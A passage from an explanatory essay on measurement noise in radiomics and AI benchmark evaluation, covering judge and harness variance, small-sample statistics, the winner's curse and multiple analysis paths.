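As items are added, the ordinary interval shrinks towards zero, but the real error cannot fall below 3.2 points because P and J do not change. In one of Messing's simulations, the ordinary interval covered the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing deliberately made the prompt, judge and temperature effects large in that simulation, so the figures illustrate the mechanism, not its usual size. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, ordinary intervals also covered the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew, while corrected intervals still covered it 95% of the time.

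"True value" here means the average over a range of acceptable prompts and judges. Someone who only wants to know how one particular judge would grade the model can drop J from the formula, and Messing concedes that the corrected intervals are too wide for that purpose. Comparing two models also removes part of the problem, because a judge that is 3 points too lenient to both leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if a developer has to show that 90% of a model's answers are safe, 3 points of leniency can let the model pass when it should fail.

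### Judges matter most for safety, items for MMLU

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a model's answers are acceptable in 12 categories of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons, collected answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three judges then graded 141 of these answers under different wordings of the grading instructions. About 94% of the answers were safe, most of them plainly so. The variation came mainly from the other 6%, where the judges disagreed about, for example, whether a refusal was adequate.

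Differences in how lenient the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's mean. Disagreement about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the same instructions added 12.4%. Real differences between items in the same category made up 20.8%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature contributed almost nothing. The judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing removed, so one unusual judge does not explain the pattern.

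These shares show where extra spending would help. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats of everything would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Repeating the same question to the same judge helps very little here because the judge's leniency does not change between runs. In this application and in another that rated the political leaning of texts, the corrected standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the ordinary ones.

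Messing's exact percentages describe Messing's panel, so they may not hold for other tests, or even for AILuminate's published grades. MLCommons used a fixed group of evaluator models for version 1.0 and has used a single evaluator of its own since version 1.2. The percentages also depend heavily on which judges are chosen, and better judges did not remove the disagreement. When Messing replaced a mixed panel with three frontier models in an earlier version of the analysis, the share of variance from disagreement about particular items rose from 23.8% to 60.6%.

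A larger comparison confirms that the gap between two judges can vary with what they are judging. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two widely used safety judges on about 5.3 million model outputs from tests of whether an attacker can get a model to give harmful answers. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24% depending on which model had written the output, although all the models in that comparison were derived from Mistral 7B. It also varied by up to 25% depending on the method of attack. Because the gap varies, it does not cancel out when someone compares two models, and it can make the less safe one look safer. Both judges are small and built on older models, so a current frontier model might do better, though Messing's experiment gives little reason to expect it.

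The results are different on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many school and university subjects, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Messing found that differences between items made up about 80% of the variance, and that the models' varying strengths on particular items added 10.5%. All the prompt terms together added 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The ordinary confidence interval worked fairly well, covering the true value 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets Messing tried. For a benchmark like this one, the right remedy is to add items, and adding prompts was worthwhile only after all the available items had been used. Using the budget to ask every question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as allocating it according to the variance decomposition.

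If judges share a bias, averaging over more of them makes the result more precise without bringing it closer to the truth, and the variance formula does not show this. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight language models score pupils' essays from a large school trial that human graders had already scored. The estimated effect of the teaching programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from the human scores, so averaging the models would have produced a stable estimate well below the human one. The human graders may be wrong too, but only comparison with an outside standard would reveal a bias that all the judges share. Yang and Wang also found that high-scoring models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the items in two standard benchmarks, so similar accuracy is no reason to treat two judges as interchangeable.

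### Whether prompt wording still matters

Messing cites two studies from 2024 that found larger prompt effects. Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting choices alone could change a model's accuracy by 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the models' ranking changed with the wording of the prompt. Both studies tested older models, and a spread of 1.4 points on MMLU suggests that the problem has become much smaller.

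The two kinds of experiment are not equivalent. Messing allowed only rewordings that kept the task, answer format and scoring the same, and had a language model write them, which probably made them more alike than prompts from different researchers would be. Messing therefore regards the estimate as a lower bound. Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting, which Messing's rule partly excludes. Romanou and colleagues (2026), whom Messing also cites, altered inputs without changing their meaning and found that performance fell by up to 12% and the ranking of models changed in 63% of cases. Current models therefore still respond to the form of a prompt, though none of these newer results is close to 76 points. Rankings can change even when scores move only a little, if the models' scores are close together.

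### Different answers at temperature zero

Two identical runs of a model often give different answers, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how the hardware rounds its sums. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects everything the model writes afterwards. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical. That kind of software slows the server by about a third, and companies that sell access to models do not currently guarantee identical answers.

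This matters little for short answers. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar and translation, notes that the remaining variation affects the few items on which a model's top two options are nearly tied. Models that reason at length before answering vary more, because an early difference can grow over the longer text.

An agent's benchmark score can change between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not generally reduce this variation, and for one model and harness the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 points at the normal temperature to 1.2 at zero. Two runs on the same problem usually diverged within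 the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on single runs, and differences that small could be due to chance. The best current models may vary less than these three, but a developer can only show that by publishing repeated runs.

Temperature zero can even make the measurement worse. Miller, whose warning *GYROval* cites, points out that it may only turn noise that reruns could average out into variation that remains however often the test is rerun. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false item right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. At normal temperature, the score from a single attempt per item has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 is luck and 1/12 is real variation between items. Rerunning the test averages away the 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its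 likelier answer, so an item it had a 60% chance of getting right now scores 1 every time. The variance between items rises to 1/4, and rerunning removes none of it. The mean score can also shift. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### The harness and the machine underneath

The biggest differences between harnesses are larger than any of these effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. It also reports that changing the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Messing's scheme counts a new harness as a new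 prompt, so the finding that prompts hardly matter on MMLU is not evidence about agents.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores generally varied less, and no harness was best for all ten. The team ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance, since even seven equally good harnesses would get different scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates how much chance can contribute in a small test. Changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, but the noise in a single trial was 0.133.

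Researchers disagree about whether the harness or the model affects scores more. *How good is your harness?* finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness raised one model's score by 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a fixed harness made a difference of 5.1 to 6.0 points. But Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

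The choice of models explains at least part of this conflict. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from the very small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each in only two harnesses. The *DeltaScience* comparison used a few models of more similar strength. The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the tumours in a study vary. The harness matters little when a buyer is choosing between a tiny model and a leading one, but it has to be considered when top models are only two points apart on a leaderboard.

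Some harness effects come from limits on time or memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but switched the harness from Codex to Terminus-2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. The model could do the work in Terminus-2 but had run out of time. In *DeltaScience*, however, the better harness still led by 8.6 points after the researchers excluded all runs that had timed out.

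The machine that runs the test can also change the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources, mainly memory. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than when the benchmark's specifications were strictly enforced. Increasing the resources to about three times the specification mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that were previously impossible. For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. With little memory, the installation fails before they write any code, but an AI model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed. With plenty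 of memory, both approaches can work. A similar experiment on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, produced a difference of only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

### How far the parallel with scanners holds

Measurement instability also occurs in AI evaluation, and in the worst cases it is as bad as with scanners. In most radiomics studies, image acquisition is the main suspected source, although outlines sometimes matter more. In AI evaluation, no single source dominates on every benchmark. The judge matters most on Messing's safety items, and the choice of items matters most on MMLU. When agents of similar strength are compared, the harness can matter more than anything except task difficulty. A rule such as "always use five prompts" would therefore waste money on one benchmark and miss the main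 problem on another. Messing recommends first running a small pilot study to find the largest source of error, and estimates that about 180 model calls, costing less than a dollar, would give a rough answer.

An evaluator can store a model's answers and have ten judges grade them later, just as ten radiologists can outline one stored scan. Testing another harness means running the model again, much as testing another scanner means scanning the patient again. This is expensive for agents. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on roughly 300,000 attempts, or about a dollar each, and at that price ten runs of a 500-problem benchmark would cost $5,000. But unlike a patient, who cannot have ten CT scans just to improve an average, a model can be run ten times without harm. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

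Reruns remove only the noise, though. To average out the effect of a judge or a harness, the evaluator has to use several, and an average across harnesses may not be what anyone needs. A company that will use a model in Claude Code wants the score in Claude Code. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* recommends one standard harness for comparing models, and the leading products for finding out what the best systems can do. Radiologists have no such reason to prefer one scanner's reading, since the tumour is the same whichever scanner they use.

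Evaluators so far make little use of this advantage. Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and MMLU, and found that some report an interval for the choice of items, but none separates out the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions.

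## Too few patients, too few test items

Anna's signature could be worthless even if every scanner gave the same values and every radiologist drew the same outline. The researchers picked its two features from a thousand after seeing which ones matched the outcomes of 150 patients, and the match may be luck. Features that match by luck look better when there are fewer patients. Luck also affects benchmarks with few items, but differently, because evaluators do not normally build the model from the benchmark.

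### The best of a thousand noise features

Suppose a study has 50 patients who had a recurrence and 50 who did not, and the radiomic feature is a random number assigned to each patient. Pairing each patient who had a recurrence with each who did not gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the recurrence has the higher number. This share is 0.5 on average, but in a single study it will be somewhat higher or lower.

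Each pair counts as 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it has a variance of 1/4. If the pairs were independent, the AUC would have a variance of 1/4 divided by 2,500, and a standard deviation of only 0.01. But each patient appears in 50 pairs. If Ben draws a high number, he wins most of his. He wins two given pairs if his number is the highest of three, which has a probability of 1/3, whereas two independent pairs would both come out as 1 with a probability of 1/4. Two pairs that share a patient therefore have a covariance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. With m patients in one group and n in the other, every pair shares a patient with m + n − 2 others, so the variance of the AUC is

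[1/4 + (m + n − 2)/12] / mn = (m + n + 1) / 12mn

For two groups of 50 this is 101/30,000, and the standard deviation is 0.058.

The AUC of a noise feature roughly follows a normal distribution, so it lands more than 3.39 standard deviations from 0.5 with a probability of 0.00069. The chance that none of 1,000 independent noise features lands that far away is (1 − 0.00069)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one half. With a standard deviation of 0.058, the best noise feature in a typical study is therefore 3.39 × 0.058 = 0.20 away from 0.5. The direction does not matter, because an AUC of 0.30 becomes 0.70 when the model gives the feature a negative weight.

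| Patients in each group | Standard deviation of a noise feature's AUC | Typical best AUC among 1,000 noise features |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.082 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.70 |
| 75 | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.56 |

### Correlated features and overfitting

Real radiomic features are often correlated. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) points out, for example, that two levels of smoothing produce two nearly identical copies of every texture feature. Correlation leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky result, but if the 1,000 features were really 50 sets of near-copies, the best noise feature in a study with 50 patients per group would still typically reach 0.64. Correlation also makes a lucky result look better supported than it is, because all the near-copies match the outcome together. It makes feature selection unstable too. When twenty features are almost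 equally good, removing a few patients can change which one ranks first, so a second team may find a different signature even where the underlying signal is real.

Combining features makes the problem much worse. With 50 patients per group, the ten best of 1,000 independent noise features have an average AUC of about 0.67, which corresponds to group averages 0.6 standard deviations apart. Adding the ten features together separates the groups by 0.6 × √10 = 1.9 standard deviations, which gives the model an AUC of about 0.9, but its AUC on new patients would be 0.5. This is overfitting, because the model has been fitted to chance differences between the groups in one sample. LASSO and similar methods reduce overfitting by shrinking the weights, but the analyst has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same few patients.

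### The winner's curse

Small samples also distort real findings. Suppose contrast has a true AUC of 0.60 for recurrence. In studies with 50 patients per group, the observed AUC varies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.057. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which here requires an AUC above 0.61. About 40% of the studies would reach significance, and their average AUC would be 0.65, because every study that underestimated the AUC would miss the threshold. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Pozzi and colleagues list it among the reasons published radiomics results are inflated. With 500 patients per group, the threshold would fall to 0.54. Nearly every study would then reach significance, so their average AUC would be the correct 0.60.

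A stricter threshold excludes more noise features but strengthens the winner's curse. Only more patients would solve both problems. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of features tested. With 1,000 features and 50 patients per group, this raises the required AUC to about 0.74. Few noise features reach that value, but the contrast feature now has less than a 1% chance of passing, and if it does pass, the study overstates its AUC by at least 0.13.

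### False discoveries in texture studies

Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, examined 15 early studies that linked texture features to the outcomes of cancer patients. On average, each study had 44 patients and tested 38 hypotheses. If none of k features is connected to the outcome, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That chance was 34% for the study with the fewest tests (8), 99% for the one with 102, and 76% on average.

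That figure is somewhat too high because the formula assumes independent tests, and it is not the share of findings that are false. Stronger evidence comes from nine studies whose uncorrected p-values Chalkidou and colleagues could adjust for the number of tests and, where relevant, for trying many cut-offs between high and low values. None of the nine still had a significant result after the adjustment.

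The team also took the survival data of 21 patients with oesophageal cancer from one of the studies and replaced the texture features with 100 random variables. The best random variable had an AUC of 0.796. (For 21 patients split about evenly, the formula above predicts a maximum of about 0.82.) With the most favourable cut-off, 10 of the 100 variables divided the patients into groups with significantly different survival. The random variables also reached higher AUCs than texture features had in six of the published studies.

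If most of the published links were due to chance, they should also contradict one another, and some did. More uniform tumours were associated with longer survival in a study of oesophageal cancer but with shorter survival in one of colorectal cancer. This might be a real difference between the diseases, but another study of oesophageal cancer did not confirm the link.

### One split of the data

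According to the *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine*, researchers responded to such criticism by moving to machine learning and by testing models on different patients from those used to build them. Using separate patients removes the upward bias, because a noise feature has an expected AUC of 0.5 in patients who were not used to select it. But splitting an already small sample leaves fewer patients for both building and testing the model.

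An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, measured how much a model's results depend on how a small sample is split. They used MRI features from 258 patients with meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, to train and test LASSO models that distinguish low-grade from high-grade tumours. They randomly assigned 70% of the patients to training and 30% to testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one split, the model had an AUC of 0.882 in training, estimated by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the training patients, and 0.667 in testing. In another, it had an AUC of 0.709 in training and 0.911 in testing. A team that ran only one of these splits would have judged the model a failure or a publishable success, depending on which one it ran.

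These are extreme cases out of 1,000 splits. The average gap between training and test AUC was 0.054. When An and colleagues kept only half the patients, the gap grew to 0.092 and the average test AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.697. The average fell because models trained on fewer patients are worse, not because of noise. More elaborate validation methods helped when the gap was moderate, but in the ten splits with the largest gaps, even the best method left a typical difference of 0.134.

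### How many patients a model needs

The traditional rule is ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient in the smaller outcome group. Halligan, Menu and Mallett (2021), in *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?*, give the example of 100 breast cancer patients of whom 30 respond to treatment, which is enough to investigate three predictors. They also describe a study that examined 28 imaging biomarkers and 69 hypotheses in 11 patients, five of them non-responders.

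Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed calculating the number instead. Researchers work out how many patients they need to satisfy three requirements and take the largest answer. One is to estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points. If the true share of recurrences is φ, this takes

n = (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ)

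patients, which is 369 if 40% of cancers return. Another is to keep overfitting below 10%. A model fitted to a small sample has weights that are too large, and S is the factor by which one would have to multiply them to make them right for new patients. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic regression*, give the usual estimate, S = 1 − Q/LR. LR measures how much better the model fits than one without any predictors, and Q is the number of predictors considered. A predictor that is pure noise raises LR by about 1 on average, so Q/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that chance would produce anyway. To get an S of at least 0.9, the researchers need

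n = Q / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

patients, where R² is the fit they expect. The remaining requirement is that the fit in the sample should exceed the fit in new patients by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In Anna's case, an R² of 0.18 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.75, and the overfitting formula gives 45 patients per predictor. If the researchers had named volume and contrast in advance, they would have needed 90 patients to limit overfitting and 369 to estimate the average risk. But Q includes every predictor they considered before selection, and for 1,000 candidates the formula gives about 45,000 patients. This number only indicates the scale of the problem, because the formula assumes ordinary regression without LASSO's penalty, and independent features would be the worst case. The traditional rule requires ten events per predictor. If 40% of the study's 150 patients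 had a recurrence, it has 60 events, or 30 for each of its two final predictors, but this count leaves out the 998 features that the analyst discarded. Ten events per predictor may be too few even when every candidate is counted. Riley and colleagues found that a model for venous thromboembolism, or blood clots in the veins, needed at least 23.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, applied these criteria to 116 radiomics studies that seven leading radiology journals published in 2023. The median training set had 150 patients, and the median number of events per parameter in the final model was 7.5. Only 11 studies gave any justification for their sample size. Twelve (10.3%) had enough training patients to meet all three requirements, and the median shortfall was 268 patients. 64% of the studies were too small even for a reasonable estimate of the average risk,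 with test patients counted as well.

The shortage of patients is probably worse than this, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the predictors that remained in each final model. They thought it made no sense to count the hundreds of features extracted from each image, and acknowledged that their minimum sample sizes were therefore likely to be too low. They also looked only at well-regarded journals. Studies with external testing passed the easier test more often, partly because that test includes the external patients in the total, and perhaps also because careful teams collect more patients.

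Small samples are common throughout medical prediction. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, found that 69 of 94 studies (73%) fell below the minimum sample size, even when it calculated that minimum from the number of candidate predictors each study reported. The undersized studies had a median C-index of 0.83, compared with 0.84 for those that were large enough, so a reader cannot tell from reported accuracy whether a study was too small.

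### The margin of error on a pass rate

Picking the best of a thousand features in a small radiomics study inflates the AUC. A benchmark usually scores a finished model without fitting anything to the items, so a score on 30 items is about as likely to be too low as too high. Small test sets therefore cause noise more than overfitting, unless they are also used to choose the model. If a developer trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best on 30 items, that score is inflated in the same way as the AUC of the best radiomics feature.

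The size of the noise follows from a simple formula. If a model solves a share p of n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves 80% of 30 items, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. On 500 items the margin is 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so a margin of 1 point would require about 6,000. These margins cover only the choice of items and chance variation in a single attempt at each, not the effects of the judge or the prompt. Items that share a source text or a software project are not fully independent, which makes the real margin wider.

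### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise in this formula. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Prediction noise is the variation between runs on the same question, and averaging over reruns reduces only this part. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

Two hypothetical models that both score 80% show the extremes. The first has an 80% chance of solving any item, while the second always solves the same four-fifths of the items and always fails the rest. Both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per item, but this is all prediction noise for the first model and all data noise for the second. The second model's score never changes between runs, so anyone who judged its precision by run-to-run variation might mistakenly think the score was exact.

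Data noise does not matter if the questions in the test are the only ones that count, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. But most benchmarks are meant to show how a model will do on other tasks of the same kind, so their margin of error must include data noise.

Much of it disappears when an evaluator compares two models on the same items. If A(x) and B(x) are the models' scores on question x, then

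Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Models with similar overall scores tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is positive and the shared difficulty cancels when the models are compared item by item. Wang calculates that, for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a lead of 11 points is needed for significance if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing them item by item reduces the required lead to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once the comparison is paired.

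Wang also compared many pairs of models on several benchmarks and found that, for single runs, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Two models scoring near 80% must therefore differ by about 3.5 points on 500 items, or about 14 points on 30 items, for the lead to be statistically significant. This rule is based only on tests of correct answers, so it may not hold for safety tests.

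### A disputed lead on 250 prompts

Pairing could have made a difference in a 2024 safety comparison. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the reasoning model o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked this claim by comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public test sets, using numbers read off a published chart. On XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, o1 responded correctly to about 232 and Claude to about 222. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.12, so o1's lead was not statistically significant. They accept the overall finding because OpenAI also had larger internal test sets.

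Their calculation treats the two scores as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts. o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude failed on all of o1's 18 and on ten more, the models differed on only ten prompts, and o1 did better on all ten. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split this uneven would be 0.002. If the models never failed on the same prompt, o1 did better on 28 prompts and Claude on 18, and the p-value is 0.14. The published totals fit either case. Wang's rule of thumb would give a p-value of about 0.03. The item-by-item results would show how many failures the models shared, without any new prompts, which is a good reason for developers to publish them.

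### Reasoning benchmarks with 30 problems

Some of the best-known mathematics benchmarks are smaller still. AIME, an American competition for school students, has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They ran every model ten times on each year's AIME, under the same conditions.

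One of the starting models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 28.7% of the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For a score of 28.7% on 30 items, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points. If prediction noise is 4.8 points, data noise is about 6.7 (variances add, so 4.8² + 6.7² ≈ 8.3²). Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. Averaging ten runs reduces prediction noise to 1.5 points but leaves data noise at 6.7, although part of the data noise cancels in a comparison between models.

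The table shows how much some of the retrained models gained over their starting models, in percentage points:

| Retrained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Oat-Zero (7 billion parameters) | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR's gain held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on the 2025 problems as overfitting to the older benchmark. For FastCuRL the evidence is weak, because the drop in its gain from 7.6 to 4.7 is about as large as the standard error from prediction noise alone. The drops for LIMR and Oat-Zero are too large to explain that way. But the 2025 problems were much harder for their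 starting model, which solved only 8.7% of them, so one would expect smaller gains even without overfitting. With 30 problems a year, it is difficult to tell whether developers tuned a model to one benchmark or the new questions happened to be unfavourable to it.

### No failures in a hundred trials

A tiny sample is sometimes enough. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, because a model could not do that by guessing. This argument applies only to the first such unexpected success. Once several models solve some of the items in a small, difficult benchmark, comparing them requires the usual statistics.

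Proving that a model does not do something takes far more trials. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. The standard error formula gives zero, since p(1 − p) is zero, but the model may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n this is

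p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 100 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million harmful requests. One failure in the 100 trials raises the limit to 4.7%. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

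Beyer and colleagues found that the common public datasets for testing AI safety have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of them. Some evaluations use 40 or 50 prompts. Even if a model had no failures on 500 prompts, the result could not rule out a failure rate of 0.6%.

Running each of 100 prompts ten times does not give 1,000 independent trials, because the reruns show how reliably the model handles those prompts but little about how it handles others. Near-identical prompts cause a similar problem. Beyer and colleagues note that the prompts in widely used sets such as AdvBench are highly repetitive, so 500 of them may contain much less information than 500 different requests. The rule of three also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, but an attacker will look for the requests the model handles worst.

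## Many defensible analyses and the habit of reporting the best one

The researchers who predicted Anna's risk made many choices. They sorted the grey values into bins 25 units wide, kept two features and fitted a regression. Another competent team might have used bins 15 units wide, kept eight features and fitted a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Statisticians call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each is defensible, and any of them can change the result. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on each analysis, but it doesn't reduce the number of analyses the researchers can choose from.

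### Counting the paths

Suppose the team considers three bin widths, six ways of normalising the grey values, four sets of filters, eight methods of feature selection and eight types of classifier (the model that turns features into a prediction). That makes 3 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 8 = 4,608 possible analyses of the same 150 patients. If the team also considers seven values for the number of features to keep, the total is 32,256. Pozzi and colleagues point out that studies of how a tumour changes over time allow even more analyses, because the analyst also chooses which scans to compare and how.

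The best of ten equally good analyses typically looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Suppose the measured AUCs differ only by chance and have the same standard error. The best one is less than z standard errors above the true AUC only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. This probability is one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, which happens at z = 1.5.

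| Equal variants tried | Average gain from reporting the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 4,608 | 3.7 |

The table assumes independent errors, but analyses of the same patients share much of their chance error. If every two results have correlation ρ, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because it comes only from the chance error that the analyses don't share. Suppose the researchers hold back 45 patients for testing, 18 of whom had a recurrence. The AUC of a worthless signature then has a standard error of 0.089, by the formula in the previous section. With ρ = 0.8, the best of ten worthless signatures would have an average AUC of 0.56, and the best of all 4,608 would average about 0.65.

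Readers can end up seeing only the luckiest analysis even if nobody cheats. An analyst who gets an AUC of 0.58 may reasonably suspect a bad setting and try another, but few analysts look for a fault after getting 0.75. Someone who runs only one analysis may still have chosen it after looking at the data, and would have chosen differently with other patients. If fifty hospitals each run a single analysis that they fixed in advance, but only those with the best results publish, the published results will be inflated.

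### 288 versions of one dataset

In *Open-radiomics*, Namdar, Wagner and colleagues (2022) ran many of these analyses and reported how the results varied. They used MRI scans of 369 adults with glioma, a type of brain tumour, of whom 76 had low-grade tumours and 293 had high-grade tumours. They combined four kinds of MRI image, three bin widths, six normalisation options and four choices of which part of the tumour to measure, which gave 288 versions of the dataset, each with 1,710 features. For each version, they trained random forests to tell the two grades apart and tested them on a fifth of the patients. They did this for 100 random splits, which produced 28,800 test results.

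The best version had an average AUC of 0.956, but 28 of the 288 versions reached 1.00 at least once, and 140 had a highest result above 0.99. Chance can easily explain these results because each test group had only about 74 patients, about 15 of them with low-grade tumours. The best version's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.033 between splits. The highest of 100 results would normally be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, which here would exceed the maximum possible AUC of 1.

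Bin width made almost no difference, with average AUCs of 0.892, 0.891 and 0.890 for the three widths, probably because the team refitted the model to each new scale. The kind of image and the part of the tumour mattered much more. Scans taken after an injection of contrast dye averaged 0.931, compared with 0.864 for the least useful kind of image. A difference that persists over so many splits is unlikely to come from a lucky split, although all the splits reuse the same 369 patients. Choosing the better image is therefore sensible, but it becomes misleading when an analyst tries several images, picks one by its test result and reports that result as if it were the only one. The choice between the top three versions was close to arbitrary, since they differed only in normalisation and averaged 0.956, 0.955 and 0.954.

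### Equally good models with different features

The choice of analysis also affects which features a paper presents as important. *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model* (Demircioğlu, 2022) combined eight feature selection methods with eight classifiers, giving 64 models for each of 14 public datasets of 51 to 768 patients. In 508 of 882 comparisons (58%), a model's AUC did not differ significantly from that of the best model on the same dataset, an average of about 36 such models per dataset.

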